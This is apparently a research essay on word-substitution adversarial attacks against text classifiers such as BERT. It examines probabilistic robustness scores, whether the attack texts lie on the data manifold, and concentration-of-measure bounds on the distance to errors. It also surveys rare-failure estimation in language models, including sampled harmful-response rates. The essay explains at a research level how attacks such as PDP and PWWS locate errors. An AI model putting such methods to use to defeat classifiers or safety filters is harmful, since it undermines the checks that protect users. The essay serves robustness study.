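Of the 934,926 texts, only 50 have a single swap. A random sample of 5,000 would most likely contain none of them. A hypothetical classifier that mislabels every version with one, two or three swaps and correctly labels all the rest would have a PR of 0.983 for this sentence.

No real classifier behaves like that, but the example shows that PR reflects almost nothing about how a model handles lightly altered texts. For an IMDb review of average length, r is about 54 words, while PDP changes four or five. The attack results and the PR results therefore concern texts at very different distances from the original review. We would learn more about the region where attacks succeed from PR at r = 5, and 5,000 draws would be enough to estimate it.

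### How a fooling combination can be close and still rare

A second example shows how the attack results and the high PR scores can both be right. Suppose a review has 100 replaceable words with five synonyms each, and r is 54. Suppose also that four particular swaps together fool the classifier, whatever happens to the other words, and that nothing else does. An attacker needs to change only four words, so R is 3.

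How often would a random text from Ω₅₄(X) contain this combination? Most texts in the space have exactly 54 swaps. For such a text, the chance that all four positions are among the 54 changed ones is

(54 × 53 × 52 × 51) / (100 × 99 × 98 × 97) ≈ 0.081

Each of the four positions must also have the right synonym out of five, which has a probability of (1/5)⁴ = 1/625. Multiplying the two probabilities gives about 1 in 7,750. Including the texts with fewer than 54 swaps lowers this to about 1 in 7,900.

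This review's PR would be about 0.9999. A sample of 5,000 texts would miss the combination more often than not, and the estimated PR would then be exactly 1. If every review in a dataset had one such combination, a perfect attack would succeed on all of them, but randomly chosen synonyms would almost never fool the classifier.

An attacker who makes exactly four swaps at random faces much worse odds than 1 in 7,900, because only one of about 2.45 billion possible combinations works. A heavily altered text has better odds because its 54 swaps contain 316,251 different sets of four. PDP needs far fewer tries than random guessing because it uses the classifier's confidence score to find swaps that lower it, then builds on them. This only works if some of the four swaps lower the confidence before all four are in place.

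In a real model, the other fifty swaps would also matter. Some would raise the confidence again and restore the correct label, and others would cause new errors. A real review may also have many combinations that fool the model. In this example, PR would not fall below 0.9 until there were roughly 800 of them, spread evenly over the review.

### Estimating rare failures in newer models

*Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) argues for sampling because modern language models are too large for the older proof methods and an enormous input space will always contain some failures. On this view, practical certification should bound how often a model fails rather than try to prove that it never does. *BEAVER* (2025) combines enumeration with sampling. It computes exact bounds on a model's behaviour for each prompt, then samples prompts to get a statistical guarantee over a distribution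 of them.

Many of these methods use the Clopper–Pearson interval instead of Hoeffding's inequality. This interval is the range of failure rates reasonably compatible with the number of failures in a sample, and it is much tighter when failures are rare. If a model made no mistakes on 5,000 random versions of a review, Hoeffding's inequality would limit the share of versions that fool the model to about 2.4%, at the confidence level Yang and colleagues used. The Clopper–Pearson limit would be 0.12%.

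The lower end of the interval would still be zero, however. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) explain in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* that ordinary sampling needs an enormous number of draws to detect very rare failures. An estimated PR of 1 therefore does not prove that a review has no adversarial examples.

An attack finds rare failures but doesn't measure how rare they are. Several recent methods search for failures and also estimate how often they occur. One is importance sampling, which draws failure-prone cases more often than they would normally occur and gives each a smaller weight to compensate. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) used it to compare language models with accuracy above 99.9%, and found that their failure rates still differed by a factor of up to 2.4.

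Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, work in stages instead. They draw random prompts, keep those that produce the worst behaviour, and generate variations whose results are at least as bad. They repeat this until they reach the severity they want to measure, then multiply the shares of prompts that passed each stage to get the behaviour's probability. For example, if one prompt in ten passes each of four stages, the probability is 1 in 10,000. With as few as 200 evaluations, they estimated how often models give extremely long answers. They tested 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

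The difference between whether a failure exists and how often it occurs also appears in the output of large language models. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to several models. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely answer, 1.6% of the requests got a harmful response. When it answered each request 10,000 times with some randomness, 74.0% got at least one. The randomness here is in the model's output, while PR concerns changes to the input, but the pattern is similar in that most requests can produce a failure, though each rarely does.

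Angell and colleagues also had another model reword the requests without trying to defeat the safeguards. The rewordings sometimes changed the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. An estimate for one wording can therefore be far off for another.

Rare failures become a practical problem when a model is used at scale. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, note that evaluations typically use hundreds or thousands of queries, while a deployed model may process billions a day. They forecast the risk from the worst queries in a large set by extrapolating from the worst ones in a small set. When they extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk.

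All such estimates depend on the distribution the inputs are drawn from. Eshra and colleagues say that their probabilities are reference measures for comparing models, not estimates of how often a behaviour occurs in actual use. To estimate reliability in use, *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) weights each task by how likely a model is to encounter it in practice. PR weights every combination of synonyms equally, but real writers don't choose words that way. So although the sampling guarantee makes the estimate of PR precise, PR doesn't measure the error rate that users would experience.

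*Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models* (Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues, 2026) tests newer models on random changes that preserve the meaning, such as typos and different prompt formats, rather than changes chosen to cause errors. It draws 200 changes for each of 200 examples per task. This resembles the PR experiment, but with 200 draws Hoeffding's inequality allows an error of about 0.12 for a single text at the same confidence, so the design is better suited to averages over many texts than to a score for each one.

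*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) applied typos, extra spaces, paraphrases and other changes to six multiple-choice tests. It grouped the changes into four kinds and recorded the largest drop in accuracy within each. Averaged over the four kinds, the drop was 2.58 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 5.13 for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. Paraphrases, the kind closest to synonym swaps, lowered Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy by only 0.38 points but GPT-5's by 5.66. These losses are small next to BERT's under attack, as Yang and colleagues' results for random swaps would suggest, but *Brittlebench* didn't search for the worst version of each question.

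## The argument from how users choose synonyms

Neither an attack nor PR gives the probability that a person would write a text that fools BERT. Yang and colleagues fill this gap with an assumption about users. In a single paragraph, they compare a user who picks a word from a candidate set to someone rolling a die, and conclude that the texts attacks find lie on the data manifold. Their argument has four steps:

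1. At each position p, a user picks a word w_p from the candidate set S(X,p) as if by rolling a die. The probability of each word is Pr(w_p|z_p), where z_p is a latent variable for that position.
2. So every text in Ω(X) lies on the manifold that corresponds to Z = (z_p₁, z_p₂, …, z_pₖ), the latent variables of all k positions.
3. On-manifold adversarial examples are generalisation errors.
4. So the adversarial examples that attacks find are generalisation errors, which explains why an accurate model can be easy to attack.

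Step 3 comes from Stutz and colleagues, who argued it for images. The die is new.

Yang and colleagues don't interpret z_p, but a natural reading is that it stands for what the writer wants to express at that position. A reviewer who finds a film dull could write "dull", "boring" or "tedious". If the choices are independent once Z is fixed, the probability of a whole text X′ is a product:

Pr(X′|Z) = Pr(w_p₁|z_p₁) × Pr(w_p₂|z_p₂) × … × Pr(w_pₖ|z_pₖ)

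Step 2 follows from step 1 because a product of positive numbers is positive. If every word in every candidate set has some chance of being the user's choice, every text in Ω(X) has some chance of appearing.

The paper's introduction states the conclusion more cautiously, as "some adversarial examples may be essentially on-manifold generalization errors". The later passage about the die leaves out both "some" and "may". A single example would make the cautious version true, so that version is too weak to explain why the attack fooled BERT on 899 of 1,000 reviews. If only a few of the resulting texts were ordinary generalisation errors, the rest would need another explanation, so the argument has to establish something close to the stronger version.

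### A loaded die

An invented example shows what is right about the argument. A sentence contains the phrase "a dull film". Replacing "dull" with "boring" or "tedious", and "film" with "movie" or "picture", gives nine versions, including the original. A classifier labels eight correctly and fails only on "a tedious picture".

If users roll fair dice, they write the failing version one time in nine, so the error rate is 11.1%. Now load the dice, so that users choose the three words at each position with probabilities 0.7, 0.25 and 0.05:

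| | film (0.7) | movie (0.25) | picture (0.05) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **dull (0.7)** | 49% | 17.5% | 3.5% |
| **boring (0.25)** | 17.5% | 6.25% | 1.25% |
| **tedious (0.05)** | 3.5% | 1.25% | 0.25% |

The error rate drops to 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, or 0.25%. An attacker tries all nine versions in turn, so he finds the failure every time, however rarely users choose that version. A classifier can therefore be right 99.75% of the time and still lose to every attack, even if "a tedious picture" is an ordinary phrase.

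The robustness score (PR), however, is 8/9 with either pair of dice, because it gives each version the same weight. PR is the accuracy users would experience if their dice were fair. If the classifier failed on "a dull film" instead, PR would still be 8/9, but users with the loaded dice would see the mistake 49% of the time.

A high PR is therefore reassuring for users only if the mistakes don't fall on common wordings. They probably don't, since common wordings appear often in the training data and a classifier that failed on them would do badly on the test set. But then the evidence that users rarely encounter the mistakes comes from test accuracy, and PR adds less than it seems to.

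### Where the candidate sets come from

Researchers, not users, chose the set of candidate substitutes. *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization* (Zang, Qi and colleagues, 2020) describes how its own attack, SemPSO, substitutes words using HowNet, the source of the candidates here. HowNet labels more than 100,000 English and Chinese words with about 2,000 basic units of meaning. One word may replace another if some sense of the first has the same labels as some sense of the second.

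The labels are so coarse that, for "pie" in a sentence about a woman who breaks a pie dish, the method offers more than 60 replacements, including "cheese", "popcorn", "ham" and "chocolate". Zang and colleagues count many of these as appropriate, which is reasonable for their purpose because the substitution doesn't change the sentiment of a review. But the die was supposed to represent a choice between ways of saying the same thing, and a writer who has a pie dish in mind does not choose between "pie" and "ham".

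Yang and colleagues kept only the five closest words, which must remove many of the odd ones, but it is harder to tell how many bad candidates remain. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, measured how well the similarity of word embeddings separates true synonyms from other replacements, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. It scored at least 0.9 when the other replacements were random words, but only 0.627 when they were synonyms of a different sense of the word. For example, "commend" can replace "recommend" in "I highly recommend it", but "urge" is a synonym of "recommend" in another sense.

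Attacks that use WordNet often replace a word with a synonym for the wrong sense. Chiang and Lee examined 26,600 words that PWWS had replaced in news texts and found that about 20% of the replacements matched the original sense, while 75% belonged to a different one. These shares are rough because the software that identified each word's sense makes mistakes. In sets of 30 candidate words drawn from embeddings or from BERT, Chiang and Lee found far fewer than one synonym of the right sense per set on average. This count is strict, since it includes only the synonyms that WordNet lists, and WordNet lists none for "pie". They did not test HowNet sets, so their figures make the first premise doubtful for Yang and colleagues' experiments but do not refute it.

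Building the sets this way also creates a logical problem, because each set starts from the word the writer happened to use. "Film" may be among the five nearest neighbours of "picture" while "picture" is not among the five nearest of "film", which has closer neighbours. A writer who used "picture" would then have had "film" as an option, but a writer who used "film" would not have had "picture". If writers choose at random from a set of synonyms, the set cannot depend on which word they choose. Sorting words into fixed groups, so that every member of a group has the same candidates, would fix this.

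### How writers match words to each other

Suppose the sets were perfect. The multiplication above still assumes that each choice ignores the others, and writers don't choose like that.

Edmonds, in *Choosing the Word Most Typical in Context Using a Lexical Co-occurrence Network*, built a program that used only the surrounding words to guess which of several near-synonyms, such as "error", "mistake" and "oversight", a *Wall Street Journal* writer had chosen. If context had no bearing on the choice, no program could do better than always guessing the most frequent word. The best version beat a baseline of that kind on five of seven sets of near-synonyms, by 3 to 15 percentage points. The program was crude and trained on a single year of the newspaper, so these gains probably understate how much context matters.

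Part of the reason is register, the level of formality a writer adopts. Jacobs and MacDonald (2023), in *A chimpanzee by any other name*, give the example of a formal message, which favours "primatologists" over "scientists", "hypothesize" over "believe" and "chimpanzees" over "chimps", all together. Personal habit has a similar effect. *Contextual Influences on Near-Synonym Choice* (2004), an analysis of weather forecasts, found that factors like individual forecasters' preferences and which words usually go together probably matter more than differences in meaning. A forecaster with a favourite word tends to repeat it, so the choices in one forecast are not independent of those in the next.

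Such links can greatly raise or lower the error rate. Suppose users still choose each of the two words in "a tedious picture" 5% of the time. If half of those who write "tedious" also write "picture", the failing phrase appears in 0.05 × 0.5 = 2.5% of cases, ten times as often as if the choices were independent. If the two words never go together, the phrase never appears, and the attack has found a text that users would not produce. The second case is more worrying for the argument, because an attack such as PDP picks swaps by their effect on the classifier's confidence, which does nothing to keep the register consistent.

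A defender could include register in the latent variables. Every z_p in a formal text would then include "formal", and the choices could again be independent once Z is fixed. But "chimps" would then have a very low probability, perhaps zero, in any text about what primatologists hypothesize. A more accurate model of users therefore weakens the claim that every text in Ω(X) is one a user might write.

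Near-synonyms also differ in the attitude they express, which matters for sentiment classifiers. "Thrifty" and "stingy" both describe someone reluctant to spend money, but only "stingy" is a criticism. Altenhof and Roberts (2023), in *Quality, not quantity, impacts the differentiation of near-synonyms*, taught 362 people two invented verbs and told them that the two had the same meaning. When the participants then filled gaps in new sentences, they tended to use the verbs differently in positive and negative contexts, even if the examples they had seen gave no consistent reason to. The experiment tested invented verbs rather than the language of film reviews, but the result fits the view among linguists that almost no words are interchangeable in every context. If a substitution adds a word that people mostly use for praise to a negative review, the classifier is responding to real evidence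 when it becomes less sure that the review is negative.

This affects the third premise, which holds only if the correct label stays the same. Zang and colleagues asked people to label 200 adversarial sentences from each attack. For the HowNet-based attack on BERT, people gave the original label 72% of the time, compared with 90% for unaltered sentences. So perhaps a fifth of the successful attacks had changed the label or made it unclear. The sentences averaged 17 words, and the share should be smaller for IMDb reviews, where four or five swaps leave about two hundred words unchanged.

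### Three meanings of "on the manifold"

Much of the argument's appeal comes from the word "manifold", which can mean at least three things here. A text may count as on the manifold if someone could write it, if it lies on a low-dimensional surface, or if it is typical of what people write.

Stutz and colleagues' inference requires only that an example be possible, meaning that it has non-zero probability under the data distribution. This requirement excludes many images. Some background pixels in EMNIST never vary, for example, so an image that changes them has probability zero. But it excludes no text, because people can type any string. A language model that assigns some probability to every possible next word also assigns some probability to every string.

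On this reading the second premise is almost certainly true, even without the dice. The best defence of the reading is practical, since a spam filter has to deal with whatever arrives, and a mistake on any text that a user could submit is a real mistake. That is fair, but the reading also puts strings of random words on the manifold. It therefore makes the off-manifold account false by definition, whatever the texts themselves are like.

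"Manifold" normally means a low-dimensional surface, and Yang and colleagues call theirs low-dimensional. A surface has few dimensions when a few latent variables determine many visible ones. In the FONTS pictures, for example, the letter, the typeface and six numbers determine all 784 pixels. The dice model, however, has one latent variable for each replaceable word, so a review with 200 replaceable words has 200 latent variables. The model restricts each word to a short list but doesn't connect the words to one another.

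The ten positions in Ω(X) can vary in ten independent ways, even though Ω(X) is a tiny part of the space of all strings. With six options at each position instead of a vocabulary of 30,000, it contains about one string in 10³⁷. This small size doesn't make it low-dimensional, just as a very small cube still has three dimensions.

A better reply is that real data only need to lie near a surface. Z, what a person wants to say, could be a point on a low-dimensional surface, with the choice of synonyms adding random scatter around it. This is a sensible picture of language, but it counts against the on-manifold conclusion. Stutz and colleagues move along the manifold by changing z, and their decoder turns each z into one picture. In the dice model, Z stays fixed while the words change. An attack that swaps synonyms while keeping the meaning would therefore move away from the surface rather than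 along it, which is close to what the off-manifold account claims.

The words themselves would lie on a surface of few dimensions only if the model had latent variables that many positions share. Take the sentence with ten replaceable words and six options for each, and suppose that a single variable, formality, has six levels and determines all ten words. People would then write only six of the 60,466,176 versions, and nearly every attack would leave the manifold. Real writers are far less consistent, but the fewer variables it takes to determine the words, the less of Ω(X) can be on the manifold. Yang and colleagues need the manifold both to have few dimensions and to contain all of Ω(X).

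Language may not have this kind of geometry. Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025), in *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis*, tested the embeddings of individual tokens (words or pieces of words) in four language models: GPT2, Llemma7B, Mistral7B and Pythia6.9B. For each token, they counted how many others lay within a given distance. On a smooth surface with d dimensions, this count grows roughly as the distance to the power d, so its growth rate can be used to estimate the local dimension. In GPT2, the middle half of the estimates at short distances ranged from 20 to 531.

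In each model, between 33 and 68 tokens had surroundings that did not fit a smooth surface. These are few in vocabularies of 32,000 to 50,000 tokens, but a manifold has to be smooth everywhere, so either the tokens do not lie on a manifold or the surface bends very sharply near these ones. Robinson and colleagues also prove that combining tokens into longer sequences does not reliably remove the irregularities. Their proof covers all possible sequences, though, and the sequences people write could form a more regular set.

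A text can also be on the manifold in the sense of being **typical**, meaning that it looks like what people write. This reading makes the claim interesting and testable, and the dice model supports it surprisingly well. Imagine a review with 200 replaceable words, where the rarest candidate at each position has a 5% chance. An ordinary writer would use about ten of these rarest words, and anything from four to sixteen would be unremarkable. An attack that turns four common words into rare ones raises the count from about ten to fourteen, which is still within that range, so the count doesn't distinguish the altered review from an ordinary one. The altered review's exact wording is extremely improbable, but so is the exact wording of every long review.

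Zang and colleagues' ratings give this some support. On a scale from 1 to 3, people rated the naturalness of unaltered sentences at 2.30 on average and that of sentences from the HowNet-based attack on BERT at 2.18, a difference that was not statistically significant. However, a three-point scale and 200 sentences could easily miss a moderate difference. The calculation with 200 dice also assumes that the rare words are real options for the writer at that point, which may well be true of "tedious" but is not true of "ham" for "pie". How often people actually write the words that attacks insert has to be measured, because a model of dice can't establish it.

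### What explains the puzzle

Yang and colleagues argue that the texts that fool BERT lie on the data manifold but are rare among the texts users write, and that an attacker finds them by searching.

The statistical claim is enough to explain the puzzle without the idea of a surface. In the loaded-dice example, a classifier was 99.75% accurate yet fell to every attack, and the explanation used only the probabilities of nine phrases and an attacker who could try them all.

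If nobody ever wrote "a tedious picture", and its 0.25% went to "a dull film" instead, the failing phrase would lie outside the range of natural text, so it would be an off-manifold adversarial example. Accuracy would rise from 99.75% to 100%, and the attack would still succeed every time. We should therefore expect high accuracy alongside easy attacks under the off-manifold account too. In Stutz and colleagues' argument about slopes, high accuracy is even part of the reason why attacks on images leave the manifold.

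One observable difference between the two cases is that, among 25,000 phrases drawn at random, the on-manifold version would produce about 62 mistakes and the off-manifold version none. This comparison is much harder to make with real reviews. BERT mislabelled about 1,930 of its 25,000 test reviews, but we can't tell from that total how many mistakes depended on an unusual choice of synonym and how many came from sarcasm or from a reviewer who couldn't decide.

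Xiao and colleagues asked how much of an image network's poor performance under attack is due to on-manifold examples. This is also a better question for text than whether attacks find texts on or off the manifold, because attacks may find both. The 899 successful attacks on BERT could include several hundred reviews that someone might well have written and several hundred that no one would write, and the dice argument gives no way to estimate either number.

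## Why rare errors can lie close to almost every text

Even if users could write every text that an attack finds, that wouldn't explain why nearly every review has one a few words away. Concentration of measure, a phenomenon in probability theory, could explain it. When an object consists of many independent choices, the errors can't easily all lie in a region far from most such objects.

If we toss a fair coin 100 times and call the sequence an error when it has at most 40 heads, only 2.8% of sequences are errors. But a typical sequence has about 50 heads, so turning over about ten of them makes it an error. The average distance from a random sequence to the nearest error is 10.0 coins.

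With 10,000 tosses, sequences with at most 4,900 heads are similarly rare. If those are the errors, a typical sequence is about 100 coins away from one, which is 1% of the coins instead of 10%. The distance grows with the square root of the number of tosses, so it shrinks as a share of the total.

Lawrence Harper proved in 1966 that, for fair coins, no set of the same size is farther on average from the remaining sequences than the errors in this example. If we scattered the same number of errors at random, about 94% of sequences would be one flip away from an error.

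### The square-root result

Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, applied this to classifiers. They considered inputs from a product distribution, where each input has n parts drawn independently of one another. If a classifier gets some fixed share of these inputs wrong, say one in a hundred, changing on the order of √n parts is enough to turn almost any input into an error. The result holds for every classifier, however it was trained, because the proof uses only the size of the set of errors.

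Choosing each word independently gives a product distribution over texts, even if some words are more likely than others. Yang and colleagues describe adversarial texts as "almost everywhere" in the perturbation space and yet a very small part of it. We would expect this pattern from concentration of measure, although they don't make that connection.

The proof starts from the fact that, in a concentrated space, any set containing at least half of the inputs is within some small distance b of nearly all inputs. If at least half of the inputs were farther than b from every error, that half would still be within b of nearly all inputs, including at least one error, which is a contradiction. So more than half of the inputs must be within b of an error. Applying the same fact to these inputs shows that nearly all inputs are within 2b of an error.

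### Deriving the bound

A bound on the average distance can be derived in a few lines. Mahloujifar and colleagues use the derivation for attacks on training data, but it works for any set in a product space.

Let X be a random text with m independent positions, and let f(X) be the smallest number of words one has to change to reach an error. Changing one word of X can change f(X) by at most 1, since one could always change that word back first. McDiarmid's inequality applies to any function with this property. If a is the average of f(X), then for any positive b

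Pr[f(X) ≤ a − b] ≤ e^(−2b²/m)

Now set b equal to a. The left-hand side becomes the probability that f(X) is zero, which is the probability that X is already an error. Call this share of errors ε. Then

ε ≤ e^(−2a²/m)

and taking logarithms and rearranging gives

a ≤ √(m ln(1/ε) / 2)

For a text with 100 independent positions and an error share of 10%, the bound is √(50 × 2.303), or about 10.7 words. The table gives it for other cases:

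| Share of errors | 10 positions | 100 positions | 1,000 positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.4 | 10.7 | 33.9 |
| 1% | 4.8 | 15.2 | 48.0 |
| 0.1% | 5.9 | 18.6 | 58.8 |
| 1 in a million | 8.3 | 26.3 | 83.1 |

The rarity of the errors has little effect on the bound. Going from an error share of 10% to one in a million makes errors 100,000 times rarer but raises the bound only from 10.7 words to 26.3. The theorem's most useful contribution to the puzzle about BERT is therefore to show that a very low error rate cannot by itself keep errors far away.

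The bound is also fairly tight. For the coin sequences it gives 13.3, and the true average is 10.0.

### Why BERT's errors are closer still

The PDP attack changed about 4.5 words per review. If the share of errors, ε, equals BERT's test error of 7.7%, the theorem's bound is 16.0 words for a review with 200 replaceable words and 11.3 for one with 100. The comparison is rough, since the 4.5 covers only successful attacks and nobody has measured the right value of ε, but the attack seems to need well under half as many changes as the bound.

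This is consistent with the theorem, which only sets an upper limit on the distance to an error, but it means concentration can't be the whole explanation. If the errors in the 200-word case were arranged like those in the coin example, they would be about ten word changes away, more than twice as many as PDP needed.

In the coin example, every coin counts equally, so an attacker has to turn over many of them. Errors that depend on a few particular words are much closer. In the earlier example, four particular swaps fool the classifier whatever the other words are. With 100 positions and six equally likely options at each, one text in 1,296 is an error. The bound is 18.9 words, but the true average distance is only 3.3, because just four positions matter and some of them may already have the word needed for the error.

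Kuleshov, Nikishin and colleagues (2021) suggest in *Quantifying and Understanding Adversarial Examples in Discrete Input Spaces* that a few words might matter so much because a training set is small compared with the vocabulary, so some words appear mostly in one class by luck. Suppose that 10,000 neutral words each occur 20 times in a set of film reviews, and that each occurrence is equally likely to be in a positive or a negative review. About 200 of these words will then occur at least 15 times in positive reviews, and a classifier that learns this pattern will treat them as praise. If "definitely" is one of them and "certainly" isn't, replacing "certainly" with "definitely" makes a negative review look more positive to the classifier.

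Kuleshov and colleagues' experiments fit this explanation but don't establish it. An LSTM, an older type of neural network, classified 94.7% of Yelp reviews correctly. Random changes reduced this only to 94.5%, while a search that replaced about 10% of the words reduced it to 33.2%. But the researchers didn't test BERT on these tasks, and their proofs assume that the classifier has picked up the chance patterns. BERT learned from far more text than the labelled reviews, so chance patterns in the reviews may affect it less.

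### What the theorem leaves out

The bound is an average over random draws, but an attacker starts from one particular text. In the coin example, a sequence of 100 heads is 60 flips from the nearest error, six times the average distance. If a fair die chooses among six options at each position, the original review is just as unusual, because a random draw differs from it in about 83 of every 100 replaceable words. So the theorem shows that errors lie near heavily altered versions of the review, but doesn't guarantee that any lie near the review itself.

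If words are drawn with unequal probabilities that match the way people choose them, an ordinary review is a typical draw and the theorem applies to most reviews. But ε must then be the share of errors under those same probabilities, which PR doesn't provide because it uses equal weights.

BERT's test error doesn't provide ε either, because it averages over reviews with different content, each with its own dice. If BERT failed only on sarcastic reviews, ε would be zero for all the others and the theorem would give no bound for them. Attacks succeed on nine reviews in ten, which suggests that ε is above zero for most reviews, but it could still be tiny. If only one of the 6¹⁰⁰ versions of a review fooled the classifier, the bound would be 94.7 words out of 100.

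The formula also assumes that the words are independent, and it becomes less reliable the more closely they depend on one another. Suppose formality determines all 100 words, so that people write only two versions of a text, one formal and one informal, equally often. If the classifier fails only on the formal version, the share of errors is 50%, and the formula gives a distance of 5.9 words. The actual average is 50, because the formal version is 0 words from an error and the informal version is 100.

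The derivation also does not match the PR experiments, because it applies to Ω(X) but not to Ω_r(X), the smaller set from which Yang and colleagues drew their samples. Ω_r(X) is not a product space, because the limit on changes makes the positions depend on each other. Once r words have changed, every other word has to stay as it was.

The bound is too loose to be very useful for short texts. For the eight-word sentences in SNLI, BERT's error rate of 9.5% gives a bound of 3.1 words, but an attack limited to a quarter of the words can change only two. PDP still fooled BERT on 845 of 1,000 SNLI texts, so something other than concentration must explain most of these successes.

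### Finding the errors

An error can be close to a text but hard to find. In *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?* (2018), Mahloujifar and Mahmoody asked whether a classifier could be safe in practice because the search would take too long. For product distributions, they found an attack that runs in polynomial time, which means the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the text's length.

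The attack goes through the text from the first word to the last. At each position it draws many random endings to estimate the probability that the finished text will be an error. If some substitute would raise this probability by a set amount, around 1/√n, the attack uses it. It also replaces the original word if keeping it would lower the probability too much. Otherwise it leaves the word alone.

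This guarantee is weak for texts of ordinary length. The average number of changes needed to raise the error share from ε to ρ is at most (2/ε)√(n ln(2/(1−ρ))). For a rise from 10% to 90%, this bound exceeds the number of replaceable words unless the text has at least about 1,200 of them.

Etesami, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2019), in *Computational Concentration of Measure*, closed most of the gap by looking at ratios. If the probability of an error is 1%, a word that doubles it is worth using, although it adds only one percentage point. Suppose the attacker knows all these probabilities exactly and changes a word whenever that would multiply the probability by at least e^λ. The average number of changes T then satisfies

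λT − nλ²/2 ≤ ln(1/ε)

The best choice of λ gives T ≤ √(2n ln(1/ε)), which is twice the bound on the distance to the nearest error. For 100 positions and an error share of 10%, the bound on T is 21.5 words. A real attacker has to estimate the probabilities, which takes extra work, but the number of changes still grows in the same way.

Etesami and colleagues extended the method to words that depend on one another, but after each change, the later words have to be drawn again to fit it. An attacker would then be rewriting the rest of the review, whereas a word-substitution attack swaps in synonyms and leaves the rest as it is.

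They also proved that trying random texts near the original almost never finds an error when the text is long. Even with 100 coins, 50 of them showing heads, turning over ten at random produces an error only if all ten were showing heads, about one chance in 1,700. In their setting, an efficient attacker has to test texts far from the original even to find an error close to it.

PDP tests only nearby texts and still succeeds, because it can use the classifier's confidence. The attacker in the theory learns only whether each text is an error, so the theory probably understates how easily an attacker who can see confidence scores can find the errors.

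*A Measure-Geometric Theory of Robustness in Machine Learning* (Huang, 2026) presents a general theory that separates whether failures exist nearby from whether an attack can find them. One part describes how much of the data lies within a given distance of a failure, and another describes whether a particular attack can reach a failure using the information available along the way. The theory assumes a smooth manifold in a continuous space, so it would need to be adapted for words.

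### Random noise and the nearest error in images

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, studied the same connection in image classifiers. They added random noise to a picture and asked what the error rate on the noisy copies implies about the distance from the clean picture to the nearest error. For a linear classifier, whose decision boundary is flat, the answer is exact:

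d = −σΦ⁻¹(μ)

Here d is the distance to the nearest error, σ is the standard deviation of the noise added to each pixel, and μ is the error rate on noisy copies. Φ⁻¹(μ) is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability μ.

If σ is 0.1 and the classifier gets 1% of noisy copies wrong, Φ⁻¹(μ) is −2.33 and the nearest error is 0.23 away. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 numbers, so the noise typically moves it by 0.1 × √3,072, or about 5.54. A typical noisy copy is therefore about 24 times as far away as the nearest error.

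Neural networks are not linear, but Ford and colleagues found empirically that the formula predicted the distance to the nearest known error fairly well for most test pictures in CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The theorem itself applies to the noisy copies, whose median distance to an error is at most −σΦ⁻¹(μ). All five networks they compared were close to this limit, so their errors were about as far away as possible given their error rates in noise. BERT's errors on film reviews seem to be closer than its error rate in noise requires.

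The noisy pictures are not natural photographs, so these results don't depend on errors being on the data manifold. Concentration occurs in any distribution with enough independent variation, so it supports the on-manifold account of text only if the dice are a good description of how people write.

Natural images may not be concentrated enough to make adversarial examples unavoidable. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) estimated how many errors concentration makes unavoidable on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and found that in most settings the best robust models of the time made far more errors under attack. The survey *It Is All About Data* (2023) reports a suggestion that other factors contribute to this gap. *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) proves that a robust classifier can exist only if much of the data's probability lies in sets of small volume. Data near a low-dimensional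 manifold would meet this condition, but that alone doesn't guarantee a robust classifier.

Defenders can also use the link between random changes and nearby errors. *Text-CRS* (2023) certifies text classifiers against word-level attacks by randomised smoothing, which classifies many randomly altered copies of an input and takes a majority vote. A small change to the input only slightly changes the mix of copies, so it cannot overturn a large majority. The guarantee covers only the vote, so the original classifier may still misclassify a text that the vote gets right.

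## Whether people would write the substituted texts

The on-manifold account holds only if someone might plausibly write the texts that attacks find, and if those texts still have the same correct label as the originals. Researchers have tested the first condition by counting words, and both by asking readers.

### How rare the substitutes are

In *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples* (2020), Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, to classify IMDb reviews. It labelled 93.4% of the test reviews correctly. They then altered 2,000 reviews in four ways and counted how often the original and replacement words occurred in the training reviews. The table gives the average natural logarithm of those counts.

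| Method | Original words | Substitutes | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random words, random synonyms | 7.6 | 3.4 | 87.3% |
| Random words, most damaging synonym | 7.6 | 3.6 | 41.5% |
| Genetic attack | 6.5 | 3.7 | 47.7% |
| PWWS | 6.9 | 4.4 | 41.0% |

On this scale, a fall of 1 means a word is about 2.7 times rarer. PWWS typically replaced a word that occurs about 1,000 times in the training reviews with one that occurs about 80 times. Replacing words with random WordNet synonyms lowered the typical count from about 2,000 to about 30.

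The random synonyms come closest to a uniform draw, and they are much rarer than the words reviewers chose. A thesaurus lists words regardless of how often people use them, so drawing uniformly from it gives rare words too much weight. The robustness score (PR) also relies on uniform draws, but its bias may be smaller because Yang and colleagues kept only the five closest synonyms from HowNet. *Text-CRS* calls the uniform assumption unrealistic and gives closer synonyms a higher probability, but a close synonym can still be rare.

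Random substitution lowers word frequency on average even when people use every candidate. In the earlier example, writers choose "dull", "boring" and "tedious" with probabilities 0.7, 0.25 and 0.05. Suppose the words' overall frequencies are in the same proportion. Replacing the writer's word with one of the other two at random lowers the log frequency by 1.25 on average, because the writer's word was usually the most common of the three. The fall for random WordNet synonyms was 4.2, which suggests that many of them are words a reviewer would not use there.

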